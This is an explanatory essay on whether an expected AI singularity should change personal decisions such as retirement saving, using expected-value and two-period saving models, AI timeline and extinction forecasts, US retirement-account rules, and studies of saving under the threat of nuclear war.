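# Do present choices still matter if a technological singularity is coming? Expected value and personal decisions

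## The argument that a singularity makes present choices pointless

A technological singularity is a period in which machines far more capable than people change the world so fast that ordinary plans may no longer apply. The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965, arguing that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes Good's condition that the machine remain controllable enough. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay.

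Some people who expect a singularity within their lifetimes make the irrelevance argument, which holds that nothing a person does now for their own or their children's future makes a difference. They reason that advanced artificial intelligence will soon either kill everyone or give everyone all they need, and that in either case no one will need a pension, a degree or an inheritance.

### The argument as applied to savings

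*Rational retirement plans*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, makes the argument briefly to people between their twenties and forties who are saving diligently for old age. Its author assumes that superintelligence (machine intelligence far above the human level) is likely to arrive within 20 years, probably sooner. If it turns out badly for humanity, the savings will do nobody any good. If people manage to align it with their values, technology will multiply what each dollar buys. The author also claims that happiness rises with income only up to a threshold, currently about $200,000 a year, and that this threshold will fall as dollars buy more. Perhaps one dollar a month will cover everything a person needs, and any more will add almost nothing. The author concludes that money saved for use in more than 20 years will be worth almost nothing in either case, and advises readers to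 plan only for the next 20 years, whatever their life expectancy.

The argument is appealing partly because it doesn't depend on how likely doom is. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% and someone who puts it at 1% get the same advice, because on this view savings become worthless whether the singularity goes well or badly. But the author calls the singularity likely and then recommends a plan that makes sense only if it is certain. One commenter objected that superintelligence may not arrive, and a person who has spent their whole income would then reach retirement age with no savings.

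The claim about success is also less secure than the claim about doom. The wellbeing that one more unit of money adds, which economists call its marginal utility, is smaller for the rich than for the poor. Risk aversion, written as gamma, measures how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises. If prices fall a thousandfold, each saved dollar buys a thousand times as much, but the saver is also a thousand times richer, so each further purchase adds less wellbeing. If gamma is 1 (logarithmic utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing), these two effects cancel and a saved dollar adds as much wellbeing as before. If gamma is 2, it adds only a thousandth as much. Another commenter under the post disputed the $200,000 threshold and took the relation between income and happiness to be logarithmic. If that is right, low prices alone do not make savings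 pointless.

Free provision would make savings add almost nothing, because everyone would receive all they need regardless of what they owned before. Even then, some people would find uses for money. A commenter on *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI*, another LessWrong post, imagines $1,000 growing to $1,000,000 by 2040, when there may be new and better kinds of things to buy, though the commenter thinks it very unclear whether capital will still be worth anything. The calculations below accept the irrelevance argument's premise and set the benefit after a fully successful singularity at zero.

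### Four outcomes and the expected value of an action

Doom and success leave out many possible outcomes, so the table uses four and gives each a probability. These probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Outcome | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | The singularity ends with every human dead. | 10% |
| Post-scarcity | Everyone gets all they need, whatever they owned or did before. | 30% |
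| Unequal | People survive and machines do most paid work, but what a person gets depends on what they owned beforehand. | 20% |
| Ordinary | No singularity comes within the period being planned for, and wages, prices and savings work much as they do today. | 40% |

Decision theorists use expected value to choose under this kind of uncertainty. They multiply the value of an action in each possible outcome by that outcome's probability, then add the results. A lottery ticket with a 0.2 probability of paying $100, and otherwise paying nothing, has an expected value of $20 before subtracting its price. It is a good buy at $15 but not at $25, even though someone who pays $25 may win.

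Most preparations for the future have the shape of such a ticket. A person pays now and collects later, in some outcomes and not in others. Write *c* for the present cost of the action, *p* for the probability of an outcome and *b* for the later benefit in that outcome, with costs and benefits both in units of wellbeing. Then

value = −*c* + *p*(extinction) × *b*(extinction) + *p*(post-scarcity) × *b*(post-scarcity) + *p*(unequal) × *b*(unequal) + *p*(ordinary) × *b*(ordinary)

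The cost stands outside the sum because the person pays it before finding out which outcome comes. If the benefit is zero in the extinction and post-scarcity outcomes, two terms vanish:

value = −*c* + 0.2 × *b*(unequal) + 0.4 × *b*(ordinary)

Suppose an action means giving up 10 units of value now for a later benefit of 15, if the benefit arrives. In a world certain to stay ordinary, the action gains 5 and is worth doing. With the illustrative probabilities, its expected value is −10 + 0.6 × 15 = −1, so it is not worth doing. If the benefit were 25, the action would still be worth doing, at −10 + 0.6 × 25 = +5. The break-even benefit is 10 / 0.6, or about 16.7. A 40% chance that the benefit vanishes therefore reverses a decision only if the later benefit is between 1 and 1.67 times the present sacrifice. Actions with larger benefits remain worth doing, while those that were already not worth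 doing become worse.

### Two opposite conclusions

The conclusion that nothing matters appeals to people who feel tired of preparing. A post on the personal-finance site Financial Samurai includes the question "If AI is going to take over, why bother trying?" but goes on to offer help with preparing. In the formula, concluding that nothing matters amounts to counting the remaining 60% as zero. If an action's benefit is 2.5 times its cost, the combined probability of extinction and post-scarcity must exceed 60% before the action stops being worthwhile. If the benefit is five times the cost, it must exceed 80%.

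Choices would still matter even if we were certain about the extremes. If an action has no later benefit, its value is −*c*, so a person should avoid preparation that requires sacrifice and is better off doing whatever is good in itself now. *Rational retirement plans* takes this into account and recommends a shorter plan, whereas a fatalist would recommend none.

The other conclusion is to ignore the extremes and carry on as usual. Jeff Kaufman (2024) describes doing this at home, though not at work, in *Personal AI Planning*. Kaufman, who works on detecting pathogens, wrote in November 2024 that AI could bring serious changes within two to five years. He plans for these changes in his work. Better AI makes it easier for an adversary to design a pathogen, so a detection system has to be ready soon. In his private life he has mostly ignored them. He used historical returns and utility prices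 to decide on solar panels and a heat pump, books dance performances a year or more ahead, saves for retirement, and is raising his children for what he calls the world of the recent past. He reasons that most scenarios with extremely capable AI are either very good or very bad, and that his private choices make little difference in either. He therefore plans for worlds where AI turns out to be no bigger a change than the internet was, because his choices have the largest effects there.

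The reasoning is sound about benefits but wrong about what a person gives up to get them, because leaving extinction and post-scarcity out of the calculation also leaves out what the person gives up in those outcomes. The unequal and ordinary outcomes then have probabilities of one third and two thirds, and giving up 10 to get 15 again seems to gain 5. In fact, the person has a 40% chance of giving up 10 and getting nothing.

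Acting as usual is therefore right when the action costs nothing now, or when its cost, like its benefit, falls only in the worlds that count. In the second case, both are multiplied by 0.6, so the value is 0.6 × (*b* − *c*), which is positive exactly when *b* exceeds *c*. Kaufman's dance bookings come close to the second case. If the world has changed beyond recognition by next year, he neither plays nor gets paid, and he has lost only the effort of making the arrangement. His solar panels are different because he pays for them at the start and gets the electricity over many years.

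Kaufman partly concedes the point. He thinks it plausible that he should have kept his money invested, and so available, instead of installing the panels. He might prefer renting to owning if he did not already own a home. He is also somewhat more willing to put up with trouble in his wrists and other joints than to undergo treatment that is uncomfortable now but helps later. In each of these exceptions the burden comes early and the benefit late, and the formula implies that habit will mislead in such cases. He also names choices where the expected change alters the benefit itself: which career to recommend to a child, whether to have children earlier or wait, and which companies to invest in. He has not acted on the last of these because it is hard to pick winners that the market has not already priced in.

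Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, also advised people to go on living normal lives, but partly because transformational AI might not come for a long time. This reason concerns how likely an ordinary future is, and it supports normal planning even for choices that require sacrifice now for a later benefit.

David Denkenberger (2025), in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, takes a position in between. His rule of thumb is to estimate the probability that transformative AI will not have come by the time you retire, and save that percentage of what you would otherwise save. With the illustrative probabilities, this means 40% of normal saving. Denkenberger acknowledges that the rule ignores the chance that a transformed economy might provide no basic income, or too little, and his first calculations pointed to saving somewhat more. The formula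 counts that unequal outcome too, so it gives later benefits a weight of 60%. That weight does not translate directly into an amount to save, which depends on how quickly each additional dollar becomes less useful.

### Three premises

The irrelevance argument assumes that the two extremes are the only possible outcomes. Commenters on *Rational retirement plans* attacked this assumption more than anything else. One listed eight cases: a sudden leap in machine intelligence either happens or does not, and each possibility may lead to a utopia, a dystopia, another world where savings matter or another where they do not. This is only a partial objection, because the same commenter thought a sudden leap would make the utopia and the dystopia more likely. A second commenter doubted that superintelligence would be one sovereign system that decides everyone's fate. People might instead build many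 limited systems that work as tools. A company that used them to cure ageing might charge patients a share of their assets and order its waiting list partly by wealth, so money might save a person's life, at least for a time.

The unequal outcome matters more when the benefit there is larger. If something owned beforehand helps three times as much in the unequal outcome as in the ordinary one, the expected benefit is 0.2 × 3 + 0.4 = 1.0 times the ordinary benefit, which cancels the whole discount for extinction and post-scarcity.

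The argument also assumes that one person cannot affect which outcome occurs. The formula includes this assumption because its probabilities are the same whatever the person does. If an action does change them, its value gains another term for each outcome, equal to the change in probability multiplied by everything at stake in that outcome. Those stakes are far larger than the benefit of a pension or a degree. Extinction and post-scarcity, which drop out of the private calculation, then matter most in the new one. A very small change in probability may still be worth little to someone who counts only their own life, but a great deal to someone who counts everybody's.

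Finally, the argument counts only later benefits, but an action can also have immediate benefits that offset part of *c*. One commenter saves for retirement mainly because it gives a sense of normalcy and has no large downside. Another points out that people with savings worry less about a sudden bill, and a third that invested money can be used long before retirement if needed. Each of these lowers *c* or brings some of *b* forward. The correction is even larger for pleasures, because a holiday or a friendship gives much of its value while it lasts, and no later event can remove that value.

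### From a yearly hazard to a chance over time

A single probability for the ordinary outcome is not enough when benefits can arrive at different dates. The yearly hazard, *h*, is the chance in any one year that a singularity arrives and ends the ordinary world. If *h* is constant, the ordinary world lasts one year with probability 1 − *h*, two years with probability (1 − *h*)², and *t* years with probability (1 − *h*)ᵗ.

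| Years ahead | Ordinary world still there at 3% a year | At 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

The illustrative 40% for the ordinary outcome thus corresponds to a hazard of 3% a year and a plan that runs for 30 years.

The 20-year rule in *Rational retirement plans* counts a benefit in year 19 in full and a benefit in year 21 at nearly nothing. With a constant hazard, the discount would grow gradually instead. At 3% a year, the ordinary world is still more likely than not to exist after 20 years, and the hazard would have to be about 14% a year to bring that chance down to one in twenty.

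How a benefit is spread over time also matters. Suppose two actions would each bring 30 units of benefit without a singularity, the first all at once after 30 years and the second at one unit a year. If a singularity has a 3% chance of arriving each year and would wipe out any benefit not yet received, the first action keeps 40% of its value in expectation and the second about 65%. At a 5% annual chance, the figures are 21% and about 50%. A possible singularity therefore reduces the expected value of solar panels, which bring benefits every year, less than that of a pension that pays nothing until old age.

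### How far apart the forecasts lie

There is little agreement on better numbers to replace the invented ones. The shortest timelines have become shorter this autumn. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By then, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They changed their minds after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI itself. In May, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028 (cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's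 No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warns equally against plans that assume more time than that and plans that fail if events take longer.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects much slower progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, with 2050 as the median date if that happens. General intelligence here means outperforming a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Even such a machine need not bring a singularity. On average, the experts gave only an 11% chance that AI will change society by 2040 on the scale of the rise of humans, and a 35% chance that it will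 do so on the scale of electricity. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues from data on real use inside OpenAI and Google that AI systems handle much shorter tasks in messy everyday work than the fast forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening.

Much of the spread in forecasts comes from how the question is worded. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian news report, summarises the latest survey by AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers since 2016. In December 2024, the researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When they were asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the date moved to 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that wording shifted the median by more than 69 years in the previous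 round.

If the hazard is constant, those two dates imply a yearly risk of about 3.8% and 0.9%, and the ordinary world has a 0.31 or 0.76 chance of lasting 30 years. A benefit that arrives only after 30 years, and only in an ordinary world, must then be worth 3.2 times what is given up now at the higher risk, or 1.3 times at the lower. The conversion is rough, since machines could reach either milestone without ending the ordinary world, and few forecasters think the hazard is the same every year. Still, the same people were asked about much the same thing in two ways, and their answers give reasons both for and against many long-term plans.

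Opinions on extinction differ even more. The AI Impacts survey asked researchers how likely human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, though only about one in ten of those invited replied. A quarter of the answers were at 1% or below and a quarter at 25% or above, according to Richard Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, as reported in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* includes higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gives about 50% with no date attached. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years,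 assuming nobody regulates or slows development.

At the other end, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the danger of an AI takeover overblown, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) puts the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Most such catastrophes would leave survivors, so the panel's figure for extinction should be lower.

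For a choice that brings no benefit in either extreme, though, disagreement about extinction matters less than disagreement about timing. If the probability of extinction in the illustration rises from 10% to 25% and that of post-scarcity falls from 30% to 15%, the other outcomes still have a combined probability of 60%. The action that required a sacrifice of 10 and brought a benefit of 25 therefore still has an expected net value of 5. The relative probability of extinction and post-scarcity does matter for a choice such as protecting one's health, where the main benefit may be surviving until a good outcome.

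## Saving for retirement

In January 2026 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, told podcast listeners not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years" because "it won't matter". According to *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he predicts that AI will surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, that humanoid robots will eventually outnumber people, and that productivity will rise so far that everyone can have whatever they want. People's standard of living would then no longer depend on wages or savings. Musk admits that he is more optimistic than most people.

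Nate Soares, president of the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made the same decision based on the opposite forecast. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction in less than ten years above 50%. He still has a 401(k), a tax-favoured American workplace pension account, from his time at Google, but he hasn't paid into it for a decade, according to the Indian business newspaper Mint. *Expert na umělou inteligenci přestal spořit na důchod*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, dates the interview in which he said this to 21 October 2026. *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, by Tangermann, reports that he told The Atlantic in 2025, "I just don't expect the world to be around."

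Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, had a more practical reason in 2023, when he was in his late twenties. He said in Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* that he was not paying into his 401(k) because he thought the long-run probability of catastrophe was substantial and wanted access to his money. Someone could accept that reason for avoiding accounts that restrict withdrawals and still save a great deal. By 2025, according to Tangermann, Hendrycks also expected humanity to be gone by the time he retired.

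Musk and Soares agree because money would be useless in either of the futures they expect. But Soares also says extinction isn't inevitable, and he works to prevent it. If he succeeds, or if both men are wrong about the dates, someone who followed their example will grow old in a world where savings still matter. How much to save therefore depends on how likely that world is and how bad it would be to be poor in it.

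### A model with two periods

Suppose a person's life has two equal periods, work and retirement. The person earns 1 in the first period and nothing in the second, money earns no interest, and savings turn out to be useful with probability *n*. The person saves a share *s*, lives on 1 − *s* while working and on *s* in retirement. If *u* is the wellbeing that consumption brings, the person should choose the *s* that makes this sum as large as possible:

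*u*(1 − *s*) + *n* × *u*(*s*)

At the best *s*, moving one more cent from work to retirement neither gains nor loses anything. The cent costs the marginal utility of money at the working-age standard of living, and it brings *n* times the marginal utility at the retirement standard. When risk aversion is gamma, marginal utility at consumption *c* is 1/*c*^gamma, so the two sides balance when

1/(1 − *s*)^gamma = *n*/*s*^gamma, or *s*/(1 − *s*) = *n*^(1/gamma)

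Someone certain to need the money (*n* = 1) saves half, whatever gamma is. Lower probabilities give these shares:

| Chance that savings count | gamma = 1 | gamma = 2 | gamma = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 38% | 44% | 46% |
| 40% | 29% | 39% | 42% |
| 12.5% | 11% | 26% | 33% |
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 18% |

The 40% row includes only the ordinary outcome from the illustrative probabilities. The 60% row adds the unequal outcome, assuming a saved dollar does as much good in that outcome as in the ordinary one. The 12.5% row is a rough version of Soares's forecast for someone thirty years from retirement. If the chance of surviving each decade is one half, the chance of surviving three is one eighth.

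If savings have a 40% chance of mattering, they are more likely than not to be useless, yet a person with a gamma of 2 cuts saving only from 50% to 39%, for fear of a poor old age. If that person cut saving to 29%, which suits someone with a gamma of 1, retirement consumption would be so low that another cent there, if it counted at all, would add about six times as much wellbeing as a cent spent at working age. Even with a 40% chance of counting, the saved cent would add about 2.5 times as much expected wellbeing as the spent one. That cut is therefore too large, and with a higher gamma, even a smaller cut would be too large.

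The assumption of zero interest has a limited effect on the best share to save. With a gamma of 1, the best share is the same at any rate of return, because higher returns, like lower prices, don't change how much wellbeing an extra saved dollar adds. With a higher gamma, a good return lowers the best share somewhat, because the saver can save less and still have a tolerable old age.

What matters more is that the person in the model has no other income in old age. Such a person never stops saving unless *n* is zero, because a retiree with nothing at all is infinitely badly off. Most people will have something, perhaps a state pension, a house or savings they built up earlier. Let *y* be that income, as a fraction of working-age earnings, and suppose that it too is useful only when savings are. The best share becomes

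*s* = (*k* − *y*)/(1 + *k*), where *k* = *n*^(1/gamma)

When *y* is 30%, a person certain to need the money saves 35%. If *n* is 40%, the share falls to 7% with a gamma of 1, 20% with a gamma of 2 and 25% with a gamma of 3. The share is zero when *n* is at or below *y*^gamma, which is 30% with a gamma of 1, 9% with a gamma of 2 and about 3% with a gamma of 3.

A person who shares Soares's forecast and expects that much income from elsewhere should save nothing with a gamma of 1, 4% with a gamma of 2 and 13% with a gamma of 3. So Soares's own choice is close to what his beliefs would justify, if his old 401(k) and a public pension would support him at roughly that level. But Musk advised everyone to stop saving, including people who expect no other income and don't share his confidence. For a person with no pension who thinks there is a 40% chance that savings will matter, stopping is a serious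 mistake at all three levels of risk aversion.

The commenter under *Rational retirement plans* who warned of reaching retirement age with no savings came to a similar view without algebra, writing that short timelines might justify saving somewhat less, but probably not giving up on saving. The commenter also thought that old age without savings would be especially hard for someone used to spending their whole income. The model leaves out this effect of habit. Including it would raise saving a little, because high spending now would make low spending later harder to bear.

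### Denkenberger's rule of thumb

David Denkenberger's simpler rule multiplies normal saving by the chance that no transformative AI comes before retirement. The person in the first version of the model would normally save half, so a 40% chance means saving 20%. The best share was 29% with a gamma of 1 and higher with the other values of gamma, so the rule cuts saving too much in this case.

The rule and the model differ because the rule reduces the amount saved, while in the model the chance reduces the ratio of saving to spending. If a person saves half their income, a large cut in saving also raises their present spending a lot, and each extra dollar they spend now benefits them less. If they save only a small share, the cut barely changes their present spending, and the rule and the model nearly agree.

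Most people save much less than half their income, because retirement is shorter than working life and investments grow. Suppose someone would ordinarily save 10%, and there is a 40% chance that savings count. The rule gives 4%. With logarithmic utility they should save 4.3%, with a gamma of 2 they should save 6.6%, and with a gamma of 3, 7.6%. The rule is thus a good approximation for people who save a small share and have logarithmic utility, but its figure is too low for people who fear poverty more. Its figure can also be too high. In the example with a pension of 30%, it gives 14%, twice the 7% that suits someone with logarithmic utility.

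Denkenberger thinks the rule is somewhat low because people may want to stay as sure as before of not running out of money, which can take more saving than the rule allows. Suppose a careful saver normally accepts a 10% chance of running out. If savings matter in only 40% of futures, the saver can accept a 25% chance of running out in those futures and still face 10% overall. But the amount needed to cover 75% of retirements is usually well over 40% of the amount needed to cover 90%, because even a short and healthy retirement costs money every year.

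He was willing to publish the rule anyway, partly because most of his readers were young and could reconsider as they learned more. Changing course gets harder the longer someone saves too little. Suppose someone plans to save 10% of a steady income for forty years, with investments earning 5% a year above inflation. If they follow the rule and save 4% for the first five years, and no singularity has come, they can still reach the same sum by saving 12% for the remaining thirty-five. If they save nothing for the first ten years, as Soares has done for the last ten, they need to save 18% for the next thirty. Saving 12% is easy to manage, but saving 18%, though possible for a software engineer, is much harder for someone whose income is already tight.

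Denkenberger names two exceptions. People who expect to lose their job to automation soon have more use for savings, though he thinks being able to change occupation would help them even more. A generous employer contribution may also raise the best amount to save. He has also said that Joel Becker's financial life model, which is more elaborate and takes artificial general intelligence into account, is far better than his own heuristic.

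### Saving most of the usual amount

Zvi Mowshowitz recommends saving most, but not all, of what would make sense in a normal world. In the model without a pension, someone with a 40% chance that savings count saves 77% of the usual amount if their gamma is 2, and 85% if it is 3. His advice therefore suits fairly cautious people, even if they think a singularity is likely.

His own argument is different and rests partly on what the money would otherwise buy. He writes that moving some pleasures forward is worthwhile, but that a person who tries to live as if there were no tomorrow enjoys it for a few weeks or months before it feels empty. Even the shortest timelines he has seen are long enough for that to happen. In the model's terms, the marginal utility of present spending falls quickly, which weakens the case for saving less to spend more now.

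Mowshowitz also thinks that being unprepared for an ordinary future causes stress long before it arrives, and worries the people who depend on you. These harms don't need to be discounted for the chance of a singularity, since a person bears them now. He adds that someone who has planned entirely around one forecast will find it hard to admit that it was wrong. This is a good point that the two-period model cannot capture, because the person in the model never learns anything. Real savers can revise *n* every year, but only if they are still willing to look at the evidence.

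He also prefers to talk about building up assets rather than saving for retirement, because money might be very valuable in some of the strange futures, whether or not anyone retires in them. This argument depends on what capital would buy after a singularity, and is related to the case for owning capital in case wages disappear. If the argument is right, the 60% row of the table is a better guide than the 40% row, and even 60% may be too low.

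### Getting at the money early

Hendrycks objected to tying up money in a retirement account, but US rules make early withdrawal easier than it may appear. Contributions to a traditional 401(k) are made before income tax, and the saver pays the tax on withdrawal. Withdrawals before age 59½ usually incur a further 10% penalty. Mowshowitz calls this penalty modest in the circumstances and estimates that emptying an account takes about a week. With a Roth account, the saver pays income tax before contributing, and withdrawals in retirement are tax-free. People who hold a Roth IRA, the individual version, can withdraw their own contributions at any time without tax or penalty, but early withdrawals of the growth incur both.

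The table compares these accounts with an ordinary brokerage account, starting from $100 of pre-tax pay. The figures assume 7% annual growth, a 24% income tax rate throughout, and a 15% tax on gains when investments in the ordinary account are sold.

| Where the $100 goes | Emptied early, after 10 years | Kept until retirement, after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional account | $130 | $579 |
| Roth account | $125 | $579 |
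| Ordinary account | $138 | $503 |
| Traditional account with a 50% employer match | $195 | $868 |

Compared with using the ordinary account, a saver ends up 6% worse off if they have to empty the traditional account after ten years, and 15% better off if they keep it until retirement. Someone who thinks the two equally likely should still use the traditional account, although the early access Hendrycks wants then costs about 6 cents on the dollar. The employer match outweighs everything else in the table. If an employer adds 50 cents to each dollar and the saver is entitled to keep it, the saver is ahead from the first day, even after paying the penalty. So even someone who is almost sure a singularity will come within ten years usually has reason to contribute up to the match, as long as they would have time to spend the money.

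Mowshowitz argues that it doesn't take very many years for the tax advantages to outgrow the penalty. That is plausible as an average over savers who might or might not need their money early. For someone who does empty the account early, it depends on their investments and their tax rate at withdrawal. In this example, a traditional account full of shares takes about 31 years to overtake the ordinary account after the penalty. If the investments pay the same return as interest, which is taxed every year outside the pension account, it takes about nine years. A saver whose income has collapsed, so that the withdrawal is taxed at only 12%, comes out ahead at once.

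Roth accounts suit people who may need their money soon. With these tax rates, a Roth account is cheaper to empty than a traditional one for the first seven years or so, because most of the money in it is still contributions. After that, most of it is growth, and the traditional account is cheaper to empty. This matters for someone who buys AI companies' shares inside a Roth account, expecting them to soar. If nearly the whole balance is growth and the saver pays the top rate of federal income tax, an early withdrawal costs 47%, against 23.8% on a gain in an ordinary account. A dollar outside the Roth account would then be worth 44% more than a dollar inside it. People with several years' warning can instead move money from a traditional account into a Roth one, pay the income tax, and withdraw the converted sum without penalty after five years.

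Pension accounts also have protections that could matter after a disruption short of catastrophe. US law shields most retirement savings from creditors in bankruptcy, and many means tests exclude them. If governments responded to mass unemployment with payments restricted to people without assets, money in a pension might count less against a claimant than money in a bank. Nobody can know what those rules would be.

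### What savers did under the threat of nuclear war

People have faced a version of this decision before. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, joined the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the Pentagon, in the late 1950s. According to Bunk's *Daniel Ellsberg Is Still Thinking About the Papers*, he and his colleagues thought they were working to save the world, but he thought success so unlikely that he did not pay into RAND's "extremely generous" retirement plan. Mowshowitz tells the story of RAND's staff in general and thinks they were perhaps not so crazy, given the close calls of the Cold War. Ellsberg was still alive to describe his decision in a book almost sixty years later, but that alone does not show that it was a bad decision when he made it.

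The economist Joel Slemrod looked for the same behaviour in the whole American economy in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982). He compared the private saving rate in each year from 1948 to 1979 with the Doomsday Clock, which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* move closer to midnight when they judge the danger of nuclear war to be greater. After allowing for income, wealth and unemployment, he estimated that a move from twelve minutes to midnight, the clock's safest setting in those years, to two minutes, its most dangerous, was associated with a saving rate 1.7 percentage points lower. This is a large estimate, since the saving rate averaged 10.2% and typically varied by about 1.1 points.

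Slemrod then used a two-period model, much like the one above, to test whether rational savers would react so strongly. He tried several values for the change in the perceived chance of war, from 5 to 20 percentage points over about thirty years, and for people's willingness to shift spending between periods. The model predicted a fall in saving of 0.4 to 6.2 points, depending on these values. The observed fall of 1.7 points is well within that range, but the range is so wide that almost any plausible result would have fit.

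The study's weakness is that the clock changed only eight times in thirty-two years. That left few separate episodes to compare, and any slow change in American life that followed the same path would produce the same correlation. Slemrod also multiplied the clock's reading by the size of the Soviet arsenal and found larger effects, but the arsenal grew throughout the period, so these may reflect other things that were growing too. He did not consider the evidence decisive. The published version, *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986), added a measure of press coverage of nuclear war, found a similar relationship and repeated that the tests were not conclusive.

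In *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings*, Russett and his co-authors (1994) later addressed the objection that the clock records the opinions of experts rather than savers. They assembled a long series of polls on the American public's expectation of nuclear war and analysed it together with the clock. Expecting war went with lower saving in much of the period from 1948 to 1993, though evidently not all of it.

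Comparing countries avoids the problem of slow trends but brings others. In *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, Slemrod (1988) compared private saving rates in twenty rich countries in 1981–84 with the share of people in each who told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was 50% or more. After he controlled for income growth, the age of the population, public pensions and work among older men, a share 10 percentage points higher was associated with a saving rate 4.1 points lower. The difference was 4.3 points when he left out the United States, where fear was greatest and saving among the lowest.

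These figures depend on giving large countries more weight. When Slemrod counted every country equally, the estimate fell to 2.2 points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect could easily be zero. The estimate is weak because some countries don't fit the pattern. Sweden saved about as little as the United States (9.5% and 9.6%), although only 30% of Swedes with an opinion thought war at least an even chance, against 54.5% of Americans. The Japanese saved twice as much as either, with 38% rating war that likely. With only twenty countries and six explanatory variables, a few unusual cases can change the estimate.

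The size of the main estimate is also hard to explain by fear alone. The twenty countries saved about 15% on average. If a tenth of a typical population came to expect war and stopped saving completely, the national rate would fall by about 1.5 points, far less than the estimated 4.1. Other people may also have become more afraid without reaching the 50% mark. More probably, part of the difference comes from something else that distinguishes fearful countries from calm ones, such as general pessimism, easy credit or trust in public institutions. Slemrod cites a 1985 study by Bruce Russett and Miles Lackey that found no consistent relationship between fear of war and national saving in several advanced countries, but did find one among individual American savers.

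Individual answers are better evidence, since they connect a person's fear with the same person's savings. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used American telephone surveys from April and October 1990, when the Cold War was ending. The share of Americans who saw at least an even chance of a world war within ten years had fallen from 52% in late 1983 to 29% in 1989. Respondents who feared nuclear war more were less likely to be adding to their savings rather than drawing on them. Their saving had risen less or fallen more, and they planned to save less relative to what they already saved. The relationship remained after adjusting for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

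Even so, people's fears were not randomly assigned, so something else may explain why the fearful save less. A person who expects nuclear war may also expect inflation or another recession, or may dislike planning and later give the threat of war as the reason. Controlling for psychological traits reduces this problem only as far as a telephone survey can measure them. Taken together, the studies make it fairly likely that fear of catastrophe lowers saving somewhat, but they are poor evidence of how much.

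In December 1981, 76% of Americans told pollsters that war was likely within a few years, and in the 1950s and 1960s between 40% and 65% of those with an opinion expected a world war within five years. Americans still saved about a tenth of their income. They may not have fully believed their answers, but even if they did, the two-period model suggests that people who might live to be old and poor should keep saving even when they are very afraid of war.

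### Surveys of workers who worry about AI

The nuclear studies are only a partial guide to AI, because a nuclear war would have made savings worthless and brought no benefit. AI may also leave people alive but without wages, which is a reason to save more. In 2023, Marketplace met people on both sides of the choice between saving more and saving less. Sharon Korinek, whose husband Anton is an economist who studies AI, had been careful with money all her life, but that year the family was taking an extra, very expensive holiday.

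The best recent data come from *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026), which draws on questions put to a nationally representative panel of about 1,300 US household heads in December 2024 and December 2025. The share of workers who expected to save a lower proportion of their earnings in the coming year rose from 11% to 21%. In 2025, about 10% of workers feared losing their own job to AI. These workers were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save less, after adjusting for income, age, recent saving and other characteristics.

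Economists would usually predict the opposite, since people who fear for their wages have a reason to save. Chapleau and colleagues suggest that the worried workers may already have been in financial difficulty, or expected to be soon. Their other results fit that explanation. Among workers who could no longer afford what they had bought the year before, 35% expected to save less, compared with 11% of those who still could. Workers with both worries were the most likely to expect to save less. A belief that money will soon be useless could produce the same pattern, but the survey gives no particular reason to think many respondents held it.

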